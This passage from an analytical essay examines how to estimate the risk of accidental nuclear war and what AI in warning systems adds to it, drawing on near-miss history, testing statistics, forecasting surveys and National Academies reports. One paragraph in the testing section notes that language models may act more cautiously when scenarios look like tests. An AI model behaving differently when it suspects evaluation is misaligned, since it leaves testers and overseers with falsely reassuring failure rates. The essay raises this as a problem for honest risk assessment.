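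The record is even less useful for detecting an effect of AI. Suppose the true chance of war had been 1 per cent a year and AI doubled it to 2 per cent. It would take almost 300 more years without war for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and a war next year would favour the higher figure by only 2 to 1.

The assumption of a constant annual chance may also be wrong. If most of the danger fell in a few weeks of 1962 and 1983, the long-run average is too low for those weeks and too high for an ordinary year. If AI has changed the risk so much that the older years no longer count, only the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared are relevant. Four years without an event give an upper bound of 53 per cent on the annual chance, which is too high to rule out much.

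Another objection is that the record was bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be alive to study it if a nuclear war had killed everyone. This would be a serious problem for estimating the risk of extinction, but it matters less here because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them.

### Near misses

Near misses seem to offer more data, because there have been many false alarms and no nuclear exchange. An analyst can estimate how often near misses occur and multiply by the chance that one leads to war. Unfortunately, simply counting more of them hardly changes the result. With *n* near misses in 77 years and no war, and again with every value equally likely at the start, the estimate is

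(n / 77) × 1 / (n + 2).

Five near misses give an estimate of 0.9 per cent a year, while 60 and 1,000 both give 1.3 per cent. A longer list means that near misses are more common but also that more of them ended safely, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If a government declassified records of a hundred forgotten alarms, the news might frighten people without giving them a reason to raise this estimate.

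Estimating the risk depends on knowing how close each false alarm came to causing war, and historians disagree about this. The five alarms described earlier occurred about once every 15 years on average. None led to war, which is compatible with each having had a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, and the yearly risk from such alarms would then be 1.3 per cent. It is also compatible with a chance of 1 in 10,000, which would make the yearly risk about 1 in 150,000.

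To judge how close an incident came to nuclear war, a historian has to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. For the 1983 false alarm, that means asking whether Stanislav Petrov's superiors would have believed the warning if he had passed it on, and whether Soviet leaders would then have launched before radar could show it was false. The people involved may not know what they would have done. In later accounts, they may also make the incident seem more dramatic or their own organisation more competent.

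It is also unclear how far Cold War near misses apply today. Engineers fixed some of the faults, including the one behind the 1979 alarm, so giving that alarm full weight would exaggerate the current risk. But there are now nine nuclear-armed states, and Cold War alarms cannot show how officers would treat a false warning from a trained classifier. Near misses are better evidence of how warning systems fail than of how often a failure would lead to war.

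### Thirty million trials

Engineers can repeat tests, unlike historical events, but the same arithmetic applies to both. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000,000 trials, testers need about 30 million independent trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 47 million in total.

Software could run 30 million trials in just under a year at one second each, and sooner if several copies ran at once. A human crew doing half-hour exercises around the clock would need about 1,700 years.

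The proposed limit also applies per year rather than per trial, so the number of tests needed depends on how often the system has a chance to fail. Suppose a warning centre handles 100 alerts a year. If nothing else stood between the AI's mistakes and a launch, the AI could fail at most once in a billion alerts, and testers would need 3 billion trials to show this. If other safeguards stopped all but 1 in 100,000 of its mistakes, the AI could fail once in 10,000 alerts, and 30,000 trials would be enough. That is feasible, but somebody would have to show that the other safeguards were that reliable and did not share the AI's weaknesses.

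These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Testers have to simulate nuclear attacks, so 30 million trials measure how the software performs on attacks as the simulator's designers imagined them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 real alerts has some feature the designers did not think of, and that the software gets half of those wrong. It could pass every test and still fail on 1 in 2,000 real alerts, 5,000 times as often as the tests seemed to show.

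The probability is even harder to estimate when an enemy may try to make the software fail. A failure rate is an average over the inputs that testers happened to choose, but an attacker who found one input that fooled the software would use it on purpose.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they may behave differently when a scenario shows signs of being a test, such as invented countries, tidy documents and fewer spelling mistakes than real command centre traffic. If a model is more cautious in tests, its measured failure rate will be too low, and repeating the tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Testers could copy real message traffic to make the scenarios more realistic, but they could never be sure that they had removed every sign.

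Results also depend on what testers count as a failure, just as Payne's figure for tactical nuclear use depended on which moves he counted. Suppose that in 40 of 1,000 tests a model writes in a warning summary that radar confirmation is pending, when the working radars have detected nothing. One scorer might call all 40 summaries acceptable and another might call them all dangerous, so the failure rate could be zero or 4 per cent, and running more trials would not settle which.

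### What forecasters think

When historical records and tests provide too little data, analysts can ask experts. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) carried out what they describe as the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the survey with the Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to prevent nuclear conflict.

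The panel consisted of 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The researchers also asked members of the public the same question. The last column shows each median as a constant yearly probability.

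| Group | People | Median | Middle half of forecasts | Median as a yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

History can't settle the disagreement between experts and superforecasters, because both their estimates make 77 years without such a catastrophe likely. The chance of avoiding one since 1949 would have been 82 per cent at the experts' yearly figure and 96 per cent at the superforecasters'.

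The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Nobody has shown that it extends to rare events over two decades. The expert sample also has weaknesses. The researchers emailed 514 specialists, 171 people with enough experience registered, and 110 finished the first survey. People who volunteer to spend hours on nuclear catastrophe may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The survey was only in English, and few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia. Most worked at universities and think tanks, so the people who run nuclear forces were poorly represented.

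The researchers tried to check accuracy before 2045 by asking participants to predict the experts' median forecast. The median forecast of catastrophe was 25 per cent among the third of experts whose predictions were least accurate, 0.5 per cent among the middle third and 2 per cent among the most accurate third. The most alarmed experts seem to have misjudged what their peers thought. This is only weak evidence that they also misjudged the risk, because people with unusual views often assume that others share them. Some of the study's questions about nearer events resolve in 2026 and 2030, which will give a better check.

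Older forecasts show how long it takes to check such estimates against events. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that estimate implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack, so it may have been right.

The study also contains forecasts much closer to Saltini and Pan's limit. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2030, a state would wrongly conclude that it was under attack and detonate a nuclear weapon in response. Williams and colleagues call this inadvertent, but it counts as accidental here. The median estimate was 1.3 per cent for experts and 0.1 per cent for superforecasters. Spread over the five or six years covered, these are roughly 0.2 and 0.02 per cent a year.

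Even the superforecasters' figure is well over 1,000 times the limit. It covers all nine nuclear states together, but dividing it by nine would still leave it far above the limit. If the forecasts are roughly right, the limit is far below the present risk. Forecasts that were wrong by a factor of 1,000 would be useless for checking whether a state complies.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

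No published forecast appears to isolate AI's contribution to the risk of nuclear war. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract for a Harvard seminar on the same survey, repeats the two medians and gives no separate figure for AI.

The closest question covers a policy much like Saltini's moratorium. Participants considered what would happen if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council developed a joint framework for assessing AI in nuclear command and agreed not to use high-risk models there.

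| Estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median cut in the risk of catastrophe | 20% | 7% |
| Share who expected the risk to fall | 78% | 86% |
| Share who expected the risk to rise | 0% | 0% |
| Median chance that states adopt the policy | 20% | 9% |

If the policy worked only by removing dangers from AI in nuclear command, a 20 per cent cut would mean that the median expert attributed at least a fifth of the risk to those dangers. That would be a remarkable share for a technology that had barely entered nuclear command by the time of the survey in mid-2024, although the forecast runs to 2045.

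There are reasons to discount the median estimate that the AI policy would cut the risk by 20 per cent. Talks between the five governments might reduce the risk in other ways, for example by giving officers in rival states a reason to keep in touch. The experts may also have overestimated the effect of every policy. They judged six policies separately, and their median estimates imply a combined cut of about 65 per cent if the effects are independent. When asked about all six together, the median expert expected a cut of 50 per cent. Some of the benefit credited to the AI policy may therefore overlap with that of others, such as fail-safe reviews, which also had a median of 20 per cent.

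Nobody expected the AI policy to increase the risk, which is surprising given the argument that refusing AI would leave leaders with less time and information. But the policy ruled out only "high-risk" models, which makes it hard to object to. A question about banning all AI from early warning would have tested that argument better.

The median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe on learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect, a danger that features heavily in writing on AI. This could mean that analysts have exaggerated the threat to second-strike forces or that few people on the panel had studied it, and the survey cannot show which.

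### The National Academies' study

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also writes about nuclear risk, proposed that prestigious scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often deterrence can be expected to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that does much of its work for the US government, his proposal eventually led Congress to order a study. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The report examined methods but did not produce the estimate Hellman had asked for.

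Its main conclusion was that there is too little direct evidence to estimate the probability of nuclear war empirically. For some parts of the problem, analysts have only expert opinions, and the committee warned decision-makers to find out where those opinions came from and how they might be biased. It also doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would be of much use for policy, given the uncertainties and leaders' different attitudes to risk.

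The committee added a fourth question, about the time period, to the three that Kaplan and Garrick asked about a risk. The period matters because a yearly chance of catastrophe that sounds tolerable, such as 0.25 per cent, amounts to 18 per cent over 80 years, roughly a lifetime.

The committee reviewed nine methods and did not choose one as the best. The methods included probabilistic risk assessment and starting with extreme bounds on the probability, then narrowing them step by step. The second approach suits a subject where nobody can defend a precise figure. Game theory can represent an opponent who adapts, provided the analyst knows what the opponent wants.

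The National Academies committee was more positive about limited questions, such as how likely a detector is to register a certain level of radiation. It also concluded that relative risks "may be more useful and easier to communicate" than absolute ones. For example, an official choosing between two warning systems needs to know which is safer, and may be able to find out without knowing how dangerous either is.

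In the second phase of its study, a National Academies committee examined government practice and found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war (*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2024). One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure. Analysts there update an assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary every day. The commander sends a weekly summary to the defence secretary, and the president received a direct briefing at least twice early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis.

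This tool is qualitative, so it does not give a probability. Pentagon requirements limited it to threats identified in official strategy documents, so it left out AI, cyber operations, space, minor conflicts and accidental launch. The only tool of this kind that the committee described therefore excluded most of the subject of this debate. The Pentagon may have broadened it since, but there is no public evidence that it has.

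### What governments keep secret

No nuclear exchange has ever occurred, so evidence would be scarce even if governments published everything. Secrecy is a separate problem, because it hides evidence that does exist.

Outsiders know more about American nuclear command than about any other country's, yet Hays calls it one of the least understood parts of American defence. The government keeps secret its certification rules, the results of its latest fail-safe review and the records of false alarms since the mid-1980s. It also classifies parts of Strategic Command's risk tool, including the tool's sources and data-collection methods. Outsiders who build a fault tree therefore have to guess most of the inputs, while insiders who have the inputs can't show the tree to the people best placed to find its mistakes.

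Secrecy can also cover findings that would be of little use to an enemy. The second phase of the Academies' study produced a report containing unclassified information that the government restricts. The National Academies published an abbreviated version in 2023 and an expanded one in 2024. The summary of the expanded version includes one of the committee's most important criticisms, that the US government had no capability to analyse how its broader deterrence strategy might lead to nuclear use. Whatever the reason, the earlier summary left this out.

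Outsiders often lack even the basic facts about alarms in other countries. Neither Russia nor China appears to have published alarm counts like the American ones for 1977 to 1983, so a model of a Chinese false alarm would rest on American practice and guesswork.

Government announcements about automation are hard to interpret because governments have reasons to mislead. A state might hide automation to stop an enemy from looking for ways to fool the system, or because the state has publicly promised human control. It might exaggerate automation to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain. A contractor or general seeking funding might describe ordinary software as AI.

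The value of an announcement as evidence depends on how much more likely a state is to make it when it is true than when it is false. In an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has automated part of its warning system. Suppose also that half of the states that have done so announce it, and that a quarter of those that have not falsely claim it. After hearing such a claim, the analyst should raise her estimate to 46 per cent, which still leaves her very unsure whether the claim is true.

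A false belief about automation can also be dangerous. If one state hides its software well, its rival may plan for something worse than what exists. Secrecy can therefore increase the risk as well as make it hard to estimate.

### Sharing some of the evidence

Governments could reduce the problem without publishing their war plans. The committee for the Academies' study held classified meetings over seven months, and the public version of its report still contained useful criticism. A fail-safe review could work the same way, with a public summary stating whether the reviewers examined AI, which methods they used and how many of their recommendations the government accepted. The Academies' committee also wanted Strategic Command to share its risk tool more widely within the government, and thought outside experts could review the tool's general method even if its data stayed secret.

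Old alarm records, like those used in Barrett and colleagues' model, would be especially valuable. Publishing yearly alarm counts after a delay of about ten years would reveal little about current sensors. If each entry also said whether software had contributed to the alarm, researchers could eventually see whether AI was changing the number or kind of errors, although they would still learn little about how often an alarm leads to war.

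International exchange would be harder. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wan proposes that a subsidiary body within the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process systematically evaluate and exchange views on new technologies in nuclear forces. He suggests the scientific advisory group of the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a model. Such a body could at least agree on what counts as an AI failure, so that states that later shared data would count the same thing. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so the body would leave out some of the states outsiders know least about.

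### Decisions that don't need a single figure

An assessor who can't give a probability can give a range and check whether the decision changes within it. Suppose a command could add a direct telephone line to its radar crews, which would halve the chance that officers accept a false warning. The line would halve this part of the risk whether that risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 a year, so the command can rank the design with the line above the design without it. Since the line costs very little, this ranking is enough to justify buying it.

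Averaging a range of risk estimates can hide the uncertainty the range was meant to show. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, the average is about 1 in 300. Almost all of this average comes from the 1 in 100 estimate, so it mostly reflects how much weight the analyst gave to the worst case. Reporting the three values separately would make this clear.

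Ranking without probabilities works only when one option is better in every respect, and AI often removes one danger and adds another. Software that halves the existing risk of accidental launch but adds a new cause makes the system safer only if the risk from the new cause is less than half the old risk. The new risk would have to be below 1 in 2,000 a year if the old risk were 1 in 1,000, but below 1 in 200,000 if the old risk were 1 in 100,000.

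The command needs numbers here, but only to compare the risk with the software to the risk without it, so evidence about officers and sensors that affects both equally will cancel out. If the whole plausible range for the risk with the software lies below half the risk without it, the decision is easy. If the two ranges overlap, nobody knows whether the software would help.

### Numbers against words

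One argument for using numbers anyway is that words convey probability poorly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as encouragement. Williams and colleagues recount this episode and cite a survey in which readers understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20 to 80 per cent. They also cite a 2018 study which found that precise forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories.

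Words can hide even larger differences when the risks are tiny. Two ministers could both call an accidental launch "very unlikely" while one had in mind 1 in 100 a year and the other 1 in 1,000,000, and they would then disagree about whether to buy the software. A minister who installs a system has judged its risk acceptable even if she never writes down a number, but writing one down lets others challenge her judgment.

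The best argument against estimating the probability is that the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose a ministry's fault tree puts the risk of accidental launch at 1 in 20,000,000 a year, half the proposed limit, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tree omits a route to launch with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the risk, ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the ministry would have to be 99.995 per cent sure that no such route existed. Nobody could honestly claim to be that sure about a system with more than 200 parts, tired crews and an intelligent enemy.

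The published figure would still be 1 in 20,000,000. Officials could cite it to justify connecting another tool to the warning system, and critics without access to the secret inputs would find it hard to rebut. The omissions would also tend to make the figure too low, because a route that nobody has thought of adds nothing to it.

Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that this objection is itself a useful calculation, because it shows that a claim of extreme safety needs extreme confidence in the model. They are right, but this supports a more limited use of numbers than setting a yearly limit on the probability of accidental launch.

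Refuting a claim of safety takes far less evidence than establishing one. If a contractor says that its classifier fails once in 10,000,000 alerts and it fails twice in the first 1,000 realistic tests, the claim is almost certainly false. If it passes all 1,000, the tests show only that its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent. Supporting the contractor's figure with the same confidence would take about 30 million trials without a failure. A ministry could therefore reject the software after the two failures, but would be wrong to treat 1,000 passes as proof that it is safe enough for nuclear warning.
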